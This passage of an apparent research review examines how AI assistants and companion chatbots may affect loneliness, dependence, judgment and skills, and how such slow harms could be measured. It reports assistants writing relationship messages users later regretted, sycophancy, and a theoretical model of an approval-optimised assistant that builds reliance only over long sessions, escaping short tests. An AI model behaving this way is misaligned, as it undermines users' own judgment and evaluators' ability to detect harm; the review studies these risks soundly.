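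A second year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still be doing so a year later. Those who were intensive users at the follow-up spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but the important links are between measures they took at the same time, in the second survey. The same pattern could appear if people who were already unhappy and had stopped going out turned to chatbots. After accounting for earlier well-being and later use, the researchers found no significant direct link between chatbot use at the start and well-being a year later.

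The estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being through reduced in-person contact is also very small. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice.

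### Two weeks without an assistant

Researchers can test more directly whether AI displaces human contact by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

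Most of these people (84%) said they used AI mainly for productivity, rather than as a friend. The result suggests that an assistant can reduce human contact just by being useful. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT how to reference a book, instead of asking the student next to her, misses the conversation that might have followed.

The evidence for lower loneliness is fairly weak. If the break had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about three times in 100. Participants also knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. Two weeks after they started using AI again, the estimated benefit was even larger. Perhaps the contacts they had made during the break lasted, but if using AI made people lonely, the loneliness should have come back at some point.

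### Displacement, selection or a loop

People who use chatbots for company are lonelier on average. This may be because chatbots replace human company, because lonely people seek out chatbots, or because loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other.

The evidence is strongest that lonely people seek out chatbots. Folk and Dunn found this link with both of their measures. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users, who often said they had turned to AI companions when lonely, grieving or recovering from a break-up. The same researchers found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of similar people. But if users tend to start during a crisis, people who were similar beforehand may not be a fair comparison.

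A user's personality and social network also seem to matter more for loneliness than how much they use a companion. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that use didn't directly predict loneliness, but the size of a person's social network and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, helped explain it.

The trial in which people gave up AI provides some support for displacement. The flattery trial found no change in time spent with others, and the MIT and OpenAI trial found no effect of its assigned conditions on socialising. But those two trials compared different kinds of chatbot, not different amounts of time spent with one. Chatting for ten minutes a day displaces at most ten minutes of company, while chatting for three hours every night could displace most of a person's evenings with friends. No trial has assigned anyone to chat that much.

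A loop requires both b and d in the equations above to be positive, as they were for Folk and Dunn's single question. Whether it becomes a vicious circle depends on their size. Suppose half of any change in loneliness or chatbot use carries over to the next survey, and b and d are both 0.1. Summed over all surveys, a single one-point rise in loneliness would total 2 points without the loop and about 2.1 with it. If b and d were both 0.4, the total would be 5.6 points, and at 0.5 the extra loneliness would never fade.

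These numbers are invented, but a weak loop fits the small average effects in the trials. For most adults, chatbot use and loneliness therefore seem to be linked largely because lonely people seek out chatbots, though chatbots may also make people slightly lonelier. Even with a small average effect, the loop could be strong for a minority, such as people who have nobody else to talk to and find each evening without the chatbot harder than the last.

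### What this means for teenagers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults, including university students. The main recent source on younger people is a November 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

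A one-time survey is a good way to measure how common a behavior is and who does it. In this survey, 33% of young people used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI companions, at least 26 of every 33 users, or roughly four in five, also had a strong friendship in person.

Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from their findings whether chatbots made anyone lonely, the same limit as in the JED Foundation's survey. The age range also includes many adults, so the overall figures don't describe minors alone.

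No published randomised trial appears to have tested how a companion chatbot affects loneliness or emotional dependence in under-18s. Results from adults may not apply to teenagers, because teenagers have less experience of friendship to compare a chatbot with.

Such trials are rare mainly because researchers would have to give children a product they suspect might cause dependence, then see whether it does. Ethics boards are reluctant to allow that, and parents would also have to consent. Researchers would want to read the conversations, which may include things a teenager has told nobody else. Mitchell and colleagues point out that trials are already biased towards people willing to take part. The bias could be worse among minors, since teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents are unlikely to ask them for consent.

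It is easier to justify taking a chatbot away from teenagers who already use one, or limiting their time with it, as the Bradford trial does with social media. Researchers running a similar trial of companion chatbots would need to find out beforehand which pupils rely on them most. Even a two-week break could distress those pupils, so they would need someone available to talk to.

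## Handing judgment to an assistant: 1.5 million Claude conversations

Some people let a chatbot decide what they say to their friends, even if they don't consider the chatbot a friend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them data outsiders can't get but also meant the company was studying its own product.

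### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure him into ranking economic needs above wildlife when he really cares more about wildlife. Or he might know what he thinks but, being short of time, ask the assistant to write his public comment and submit it even though it doesn't express his view.

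The researchers define values as lasting principles rather than passing preferences, and a transcript seldom shows what a user's principles are. A woman who leaves her husband because the assistant told her to may have acted against her values or done what she had wanted for years. So the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness, and so could override her wishes, whether or not he ever does.

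Under this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Deference isn't always disempowering either. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and some adults choose to let another person decide for them.

The definition fits teenagers less well. A 14-year-old who takes her values from an assistant might be experiencing identity foreclosure, but she may not yet have settled values for the assistant to distort.

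### How the researchers rated the conversations

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as plain coding help, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. For value judgments, regularly asking Claude whether one is a good person counted as moderate, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance counted as severe. Models also grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

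Anthropic gives the approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations on personal topics. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

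The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as an absolute authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were stronger. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, which could exaggerate the link.

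Actions have the highest moderate rate and the lowest severe rate. This may be partly because a severe rating required the user to hand over many decisions across different areas of life, which a single conversation may not show. If someone asks what to do about her job in one conversation and about her sister in another, each could be rated moderate.

#### Whether the severe rates are reliable

A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, suspected that false alarms alone could exceed such low rates. The researchers' checks can't rule this out. A person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. If 1 in 2,600 conversations really were severe for beliefs and the model wrongly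 flagged another 1 in 2,600, the reported rate would be 1 in 1,300, and half the cases would be false alarms. To detect an error that rare, the researchers would have had to check thousands of harmless conversations by hand.

The severe rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because there are known errors in both directions. Some conversations were wrongly flagged as the user treating Claude as a master, when the user had made Claude call *them* master. In a test, the first filter also threw out about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

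### Messages that users later regretted

In conversations that could distort a user's actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script, usually for a personal relationship. In one group of conversations, which often ran to 50 or 100 exchanges, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, chose the emojis and told users to wait three or four hours before sending. Users appeared to send the texts with few or no changes, and they came straight back to ask what to say next.

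Users asked Claude what to do, what to write and whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely objected to its answers. Anthropic describes the problem as people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude going along with it.

The researchers also looked for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270, and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, or roughly 720. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached, and many regretted it at once. Phrases in the summary include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A model produced these phrases to illustrate what users wrote, so they may not be the users' exact words.

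Regret is an imperfect sign of disempowerment. A man whose message gets him blocked will probably regret sending it, whoever wrote it, and blaming Claude is easier than blaming himself. However, the study would have missed the many people who regret a message but never go back to the same conversation to say so, as well as those who never realise that anything went wrong. Most users who had taken up false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, still held them when the conversation ended.

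### The increase during 2025

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in about 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

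Personal topics became more common over the same period, but this explains at most part of the increase, because the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest rise. But the rise took months, and if new models were the only cause, it should have appeared almost at once. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The mix of people who give feedback may also have changed. If better models gave users fewer coding failures to complain about, personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even if those conversations hadn't changed. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

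Later models may behave differently. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a sample of conversations from March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships. In a test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. A reduction in sycophancy matters because it was the most common way conversations could distort beliefs. It would matter less for scripted messages, since a model can write a user's break-up text without being sycophantic.

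### Why users approve

Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of the conversations they rated, and to a larger share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This held for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and across topics. The rating covers the whole conversation, so some of these users may have been approving of something else Claude did well.

Training a model on such ratings might teach it to take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of the preference models that developers use as a stand-in for human ratings. They invented 360 conversations, each ending in a request that invited a disempowering answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large batches, which imitates increasingly strong training. The share of disempowering answers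 among those selected barely changed as the batches grew. So the preference model didn't reproduce the preference for disempowering answers that users' ratings suggest, but it didn't steer Claude away from them either.

One of the conversations shows how hard it is to say what the preference model should have done. A user has a report due, hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives similar advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14. The researchers' grader marked the first as disempowering, but I suspect most people in that situation would prefer it.

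In the other conversation, a user has written a message to a roommate about unpaid bills and wonders whether to send it. In one answer, the assistant tells the user to send it and promises that they will feel relieved. In another, it also favours speaking up, but asks what the user is afraid the roommate might do. The first answer again scored higher, 1.03 against 0.63. The preference is more troubling here, because the user had a doubt worth thinking about and the assistant can't know how the roommate will react.

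#### Hasty ratings or a real wish to defer

One of the researchers' two explanations for users' approval is that short-term ratings may be misleading, because people click the button before they find out how the advice turns out. In support of this, conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs-up than average. But the researchers often identified those conversations by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. They also report low ratings for conversations where value judgments had actually been distorted, but they say elsewhere that they found no such cases, so that result is hard to interpret.

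The other reading is that many people really want someone else to decide. An assistant that keeps handing the question back to a tired parent may be putting a principle ahead of what the parent wants.

Each reading is probably right for some decisions. A month later, most people would still be happy that they had let an assistant choose their lunch, but fewer would be happy that they had let it decide to end their relationship. Asking users again later would help to tell such decisions apart, but it would miss some cases, since people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average.

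### Why a rate per conversation is not a rate per person

One severe case in 1,300 conversations sounds rare, but someone who has five conversations a day has 1,825 in a year. If every conversation carried the same risk, independently of the others, that person's chance of at least one severe case would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)¹⁸²⁵ ≈ 75%

The risk varies between users, though. A programmer who uses Claude only for code has almost none, while someone who asks it about her marriage every night has far more than average. One case also makes another more likely. If a man thinks his neighbours are spying on him and Claude agrees, he will probably bring it up again the next day.

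If 1,000 people each had five conversations a day, they would have about 1,400 severe conversations in a year at the reported rate. If these were distributed by chance, about 750 people would have at least one. If they all belonged to the same ten people, each of the ten would have about 140. For slow harm, the second case is much more worrying for the few people involved, but a study that samples separate conversations can't distinguish the two cases because the rate is 1 in 1,300 conversations in both.

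Companies can count people as well as messages. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages, according to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology news site heise. If users sent an average of 20 messages a week (an invented number) and each message were equally and independently likely to show these signs, about 0.2% of users would show them each week. The reported 0.07% would then mean that the signs were concentrated in fewer people.

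### How reliance might grow

The UK AI Security Institute followed 2,302 people for two to three weeks after a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 76% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, as did 60% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. In the long run, the advice left people no better or worse off than the control group. The result suggests that an assistant can gain influence over someone's decisions in one short conversation, though following advice isn't disempowering in itself and this advice was rarely unsafe.

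Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants became more willing to take its advice with each session, by about 0.08 standard deviations a day when the chatbot knew nothing about them. They also felt closer to it. By the end, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, but not those in the group whose chatbot had a profile of them based on a questionnaire. Every group used a chatbot, so the decline could have been caused by something else, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. The groups didn't differ at the end in their general belief in their own abilities.

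A mathematical model shows how such small steps could add up. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, treats reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the assistant's advice, and lets it change after every exchange:

reliance next = (1 − δ) × reliance now + η × (1 − reliance now)

The number η sets how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ sets how quickly reliance fades. If both are 0.05, someone who starts by following none of the advice follows 33% of it after ten exchanges and eventually 50%. If δ is 0.01 instead, the share eventually reaches 83%.

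Oberman then asks what an assistant would do if it were perfectly optimised to win approval in every exchange. Building reliance is a disadvantage at first and helps only if the relationship lasts. In one worked example, the best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last 16 exchanges, but not when they last 15. A short test could therefore find nothing wrong with an assistant that would build reliance over a longer period. Checking each piece of advice wouldn't help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

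This is pure theory, with no measurements of real users. It also leaves out a common way of using an assistant's advice, which is to learn something from it and then make a different plan instead of following it.

### Correct answers that taught no lasting skill

Judgment also includes deciding what to believe, and researchers have tested how well people do this after the assistant is taken away. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 adults to tell real news items from fake ones, each a headline with a picture, in three sessions over four weeks. In every session, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

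Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during discussions with the chatbot, and people who had started with the wrong answer changed their minds 81% of the time. But when people judged new items alone at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of this decline was on fake items.

The drop may not be a lasting loss of skill. At the start of each session, before any help, accuracy had fallen by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). If participants had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done about as badly at the start of the final session as at the end. Perhaps they were tired after a long discussion, or had stopped looking closely because the chatbot had been doing it for them. The study had no group that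 practised without AI, so we can't tell whether AI caused even the temporary drop. It is clearer that participants did not measurably improve after a month of being corrected.

But Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them. Like the Turkish students who used a chatbot for maths, they may have thought they were learning because they got good results with the AI's help.

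Each discussion left people with more accurate beliefs about the news item, so it was empowering by Sharma and colleagues' definition. But they would count losing the ability to spot false news as disempowering, because people need it to see the world accurately. The LessWrong reader who worried about false alarms raised this possibility too, asking how many chatbots give good advice that "subtly erodes independent decision-making habits", but neither study shows how many do.

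The kind of help may matter here, as it did in maths. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, participants tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the discussion (r = −0.18) but better on new ones afterwards (r = 0.29). Rani and colleagues compared many such strategies, and the link between guiding questions and later performance was only just statistically significant, so it needs a proper test. They instructed their chatbot to persuade people, and one instructed to teach might have done better.

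## How slow harms could be measured

Researchers can study how years of using an assistant affect people by running trials, observing people's ordinary use, or simulating users with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues compare these three sources of evidence and argue for combining them.

| Source | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Whether a particular behaviour, such as flattery, causes a change in people | People drop out or act differently when watched, and trials usually last only weeks |
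| Field data, such as conversation logs | What many people do in ordinary life, over long periods | Other events may explain a change, and companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | How a model might behave in situations too risky to try on people | The simulated person becomes unrealistic over time, follows stereotypes and can't reveal unknown risks |

The trial of warm and cold chatbots could show that warmth caused people's sadness at the end of conversations because the researchers controlled how warm each chatbot was. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations covered far more of ordinary life, but couldn't show what happened to the users afterwards. Field data can sometimes provide better evidence of cause than the table suggests. Facebook reached US colleges in stages, which let economists estimate its effect on students. Researchers might be able to do the same if an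 assistant's new memory feature reached some countries before others.

Simulated users are cheap, but they give the least direct evidence of long-run harm. If a simulated pupil asks for a finished essay every day for a simulated year, researchers can measure how often the assistant writes it, but not whether a real pupil would still be able to write one. The simulation may also be faulty. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, audited the program that played the user and found that it had broken the rules of the experiment. It now treats the results that depended on that program as diagnostic only.

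### Scoring change from what users write

Researchers can't give users a questionnaire after every chat. Mitchell and colleagues discuss having a model estimate, from a user's words, how she would score on an established scale of loneliness or confidence. This would give a score for each session, including any she saved before a study began, so researchers could recover some of the missing baselines.

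They also want to look for turning points in a user's history. Clinical researchers model some mental disorders as loops in which symptoms reinforce each other, and watch for when a loop speeds up. Suppose a program counts how often the 14-year-old asks for a whole answer instead of a hint, and the weekly totals are 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 15. Her requests had been rising by one a week, then rose by four in the fifth week, which the totals would show even if no single session that week looked unusual.

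Turning points are harder to measure than levels, because they combine three scores and the errors in all of them:

change in trend = this week − 2 × last week + the week before

For the fifth week, that gives 9 − 10 + 4 = 3. If each weekly score has a random error of 1 point (one standard deviation), the result has an error of √6, or about 2.4 points. Her turning point could be due to random error or to exam season.

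Mitchell and colleagues admit that scores from text are weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly. A model trained to detect loneliness may detect something else, such as a gloomy writing style, and someone who never mentions feeling low may still feel low. Work in this field also has a Western bias. Text shows very little about skill, and pupils paste in text they didn't write. People also adapt their language to whoever they are talking to, so an update to the assistant could change how users write without changing how they feel.

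### Why short trials miss slow harm

The smaller an effect is, the more people a trial needs to detect it. For two groups of equal size, the usual rule is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

If an assistant lowered pupils' writing skill by 0.02 standard deviations a month, nobody would notice after one month. But after five years, the average user would be 1.2 standard deviations behind and would write worse than about 88% of pupils who had not used it.

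| Length of trial | Effect by the end (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 3 months | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 1,100 |
| 12 months | 0.24 | 280 |

The one-month trial needs about 144 times as many people as the one-year trial, because the effect is a twelfth of the size and the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Although each person takes part for longer, the one-year trial uses a twelfth as much of participants' time in total. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI could detect a difference of about 0.22 between its voice and text groups. Harm at this rate would take 11 months to get that large.

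These numbers hold only if harm grows steadily. If it levels off after three months, the remaining nine months of a year-long trial don't make it easier to detect. If each loss makes the next topic harder to learn, as can happen in maths, a long trial has an even bigger advantage. Testing pupils at the start also reduces the number needed. If their first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves that number, to about 140 per group for a year-long trial.

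#### What dropout does to the result

If 40% of participants leave during the year, researchers must recruit about 470 per group to finish with 280. The extra recruits make up for the lost numbers, but the study could still underestimate harm if the people who leave are the ones who were harmed.

Dropout can hide harm in a trial. Suppose 24 of every 100 pupils with the assistant lose a full standard deviation of skill and the other 76 lose nothing, for an average loss of 0.24 standard deviations. Pupils who are doing badly find the tests embarrassing, so 17 of the 24 quit, along with 23 of the 76. Only 7 of the 60 who remain have lost any skill, so the average loss among them is 0.12. A trial that finished with 280 people per group would have about a 30% chance of detecting a loss that small. If 40% of the comparison group also left, for ordinary reasons, the dropout rates would match and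 comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Dropout can also make the assistant look worse than it is. If one group has to do without AI, the pupils who struggle most without it may quit, leaving a comparison group that is stronger than it should be. The best protection is to keep testing people after they stop using the assistant, and to pay them well for the final test even if they skipped the rest of the study.

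### A year-long trial that could work

A workable trial could give every participant an assistant and vary how it behaves. Half might get an ordinary assistant, and half a version that gives a hint before an answer, asks what else they have considered and suggests people they could talk to. Participants would not have to give up AI for a year, and none would get an assistant riskier than the one they would probably have used anyway.

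*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a short experiment that compared versions of an assistant with a control group that had no AI. People who got feedback meant to help them decide what to hand over to the assistant did about as well as the control group on an unaided test.

Researchers can also vary how easy it is to ask an AI for help. In a logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when requests cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Randomly assigning the cost or a short delay in a year-long trial would produce heavier and lighter users who were otherwise alike.

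#### Tests, decisions and other people's reports

Researchers could measure skills by testing participants without the assistant, perhaps every three months. To distinguish losing a skill from never learning it, each test should cover something participants could do at the start, such as fractions, and something they are learning that year. But taking a test is also practice, as the memory experiments showed, so frequent tests might undo some of the harm they are meant to measure. A randomly chosen quarter of the participants should take only the first and last tests, so that researchers can see how much the testing itself changed the results.

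To test judgment, researchers could ask participants to make a decision without the assistant and explain their reasons. Questionnaires that measure commitment and exploration separately could detect identity foreclosure, in which people commit to an identity without exploring alternatives.

People may not notice such changes in themselves, so someone who knows each participant should also report any changes they see. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected such accounts from young adults in the US for *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. One described a person who had to pause every conversation to look up answers with AI. A friend sees only part of someone's life, and a parent who dislikes AI may blame it for ordinary moodiness. But if these observers don't know which version of the assistant the participant has, they should make the same mistakes in both groups.

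#### Taking the assistant away

At the end of the year, researchers would withdraw the assistant for a month from a random half of each group. This step is the most likely to reveal emotional dependence. Dependent participants would stay distressed beyond the first days or be unable to get through a bad evening alone. The withdrawal would also help show whether people with low test scores had lost a skill or never learned it, since people should recover a lost skill faster than they learn one from scratch.

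Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define exactly what a withdrawal can measure. Their "skilling effect" is how well people decide after losing a tool, minus how well they would have decided had they never had it. They distinguish this from what happens while people still have the tool:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

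Suppose a group of doctors finds adenomas in 25% of patients without AI. On their first day with AI, the rate rises to 30%, an immediate effect of +5 points. After a year of relying on it, their rate with AI is 28%, so the habituation effect is −2 and the total effect is +3. Then the AI breaks down and their rate falls to 22%, which is 3 points below where they started, so the skilling effect is −3. A hospital that measured only the total effect would miss this loss of skill.

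Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with changes over repeated use. In one common design, each case is randomly assigned to be done with or without the algorithm's help. If people have already lost skill, they do worse on the unaided cases, which makes the tool look better than it is. The Polish researchers who studied colonoscopy suspected that earlier trials had this problem.

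In an alternative trial design, some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times. Researchers could then compare the harm after three months of use with the harm after nine. Monthly starts and stops over a year would require 24 schedules, so a trial of assistants would have to use only a few of them.

With this many measures, at least one is likely to look alarming by chance. If an assistant has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Before the trial starts, researchers should name one main outcome for each kind of harm and state how large a difference would matter.

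### Dependence questionnaires

Studies of dependence mostly rely on questionnaires. One such questionnaire, the LLM-D12, appears in English in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026). People rate statements about the assistant they use most, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Some statements are about tasks and decisions ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"), and others are about a relationship with the assistant ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion").

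It makes sense to measure dependence separately from affection, because a programmer can depend on an assistant all day without feeling any affection for it. But one questionnaire item asks whether people feel more rewarded and pleased when they complete tasks with the assistant. Any satisfied customer might agree, so scores could rise just because the product had improved.

Researchers can choose from many scales for measuring dependence on AI, which makes their results hard to compare. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) cites three other dependence scales published in 2025 alone. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) introduces another, a 20-item scale that measures whether students keep control of their ideas and how critically they check the AI's text. These items address the worry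 about judgment more directly than most questions about overuse do. The scale's developers tested it on 143 people but say a future version still needs a structured review by at least five experts.

Milton and colleagues asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots, and 74 said they did. But these 74 tended to disagree with the statements on existing dependence scales. When asked whether losing access would be unbearable, the typical person gave the lowest possible answer, whether or not they felt dependent.

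In their own words, participants described dependence as turning to AI constantly and for everything, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and feelings to it. Many felt their abilities weakening. One expressed what Bandura calls low self-efficacy, writing, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", despite knowing that they could learn without one.

The scales may still be valid despite this mismatch. Many of them draw on addiction research, in which dependence involves distress and loss of control, whereas most of these participants seem to have meant that they relied on AI too much. Only five of the 74 used it for companionship. A scale of emotional dependence should therefore give most of the participants low scores, but that would make it a poor way to find people who have stopped thinking for themselves.

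The scales were better at ranking people than at classifying them. Agreement with the items that distinguished the two groups correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with feeling dependent. A trial could therefore use the scales to compare average scores, but a fixed cut-off would miss most of the 74. The groups also differed in frequency of use (several times a day versus several times a week), but not in session length. The participants came from an online panel and a newsletter for interns, so the study can't show how common dependence is.

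### Measuring overreliance

Researchers can also watch what people do with advice. Lujain Ibrahim, first author of the flattery trial, reviewed the methods with other colleagues in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). The simplest is to count how often a person's answer matches the machine's, but that includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. It is better to ask for an answer both before and after the advice:

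weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, hears 60 from the assistant and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75.

This works for questions with numerical answers, but a long conversation about whether to leave a job has no agreed right answer, and there may be no first answer because the assistant helped to frame the question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text is in a person's final draft, whether people check its claims or notice planted errors, and how their decisions turn out days or weeks later.

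Overreliance is a failure on one occasion, while overdependence is a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. The distinction matters more as assistants improve. If overreliance means relying on an assistant and not getting the result one wanted, a pupil who copies her homework from an assistant that is always right never overrelies on it, but she still gets no practice. Planting errors in the assistant's answers would show whether she checks them, but finding out whether she could have worked them out herself requires a test without the assistant.

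### Benchmarks of assistants' behaviour

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues gave 25 models 500 invented messages for each of six behaviours that they think support human agency, such as encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user and keeping social boundaries. Another model graded the replies. For encouraging learning, each reply started with 10 points and lost 7 for giving the final answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. The average score for this behaviour was 33.5%, and a typical reply explained the steps and then gave the answer.

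In these tests, the simulated user asks for guidance without the answer. Pupils in the Turkish trial mostly asked for the answer, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still give pupils like them the answers.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten recent models on 809 criteria in 48,540 simulated conversations. On criteria about cognitive offloading, the models avoided the unwanted behaviour only 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a simulated student for ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

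The models did better overall with simulated teenagers than with adults, but they were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try alone. This gap comes from a small sample. Judging by the totals, each model had six conversations per criterion, three of them with a teenager, so the gap amounts to 8 conversations out of 30.

#### When the judges disagree

Models usually grade these tests, and they can disagree on the results that matter most. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a model play four adults who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. They ran 800 conversations with eight chatbots, and two models judged every reply, including the model that had played the users. The judges' overall rankings of the conversations correlated at 0.80, which would normally count as good agreement, but the judges reached opposite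 conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons.

The high correlation came largely from differences between chatbots, which were easy to see. The planned comparisons were meant to test whether the same chatbot behaved worse when a user became attached. Within a single chatbot, the judges' rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average, and the judges used the low end of the scale differently. Singh and colleagues trust the ranking of the chatbots but not the exact size of the effects. Anyone using a model to score months of a person's chats could have the same problem, since they would also be measuring change within one case.

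#### From a model's score to a person's life

Even a perfect judge would measure only the assistant. Leaving aside recovery, the harm to a user depends on two things:

harm ≈ how often she meets a behaviour × how much each instance changes her

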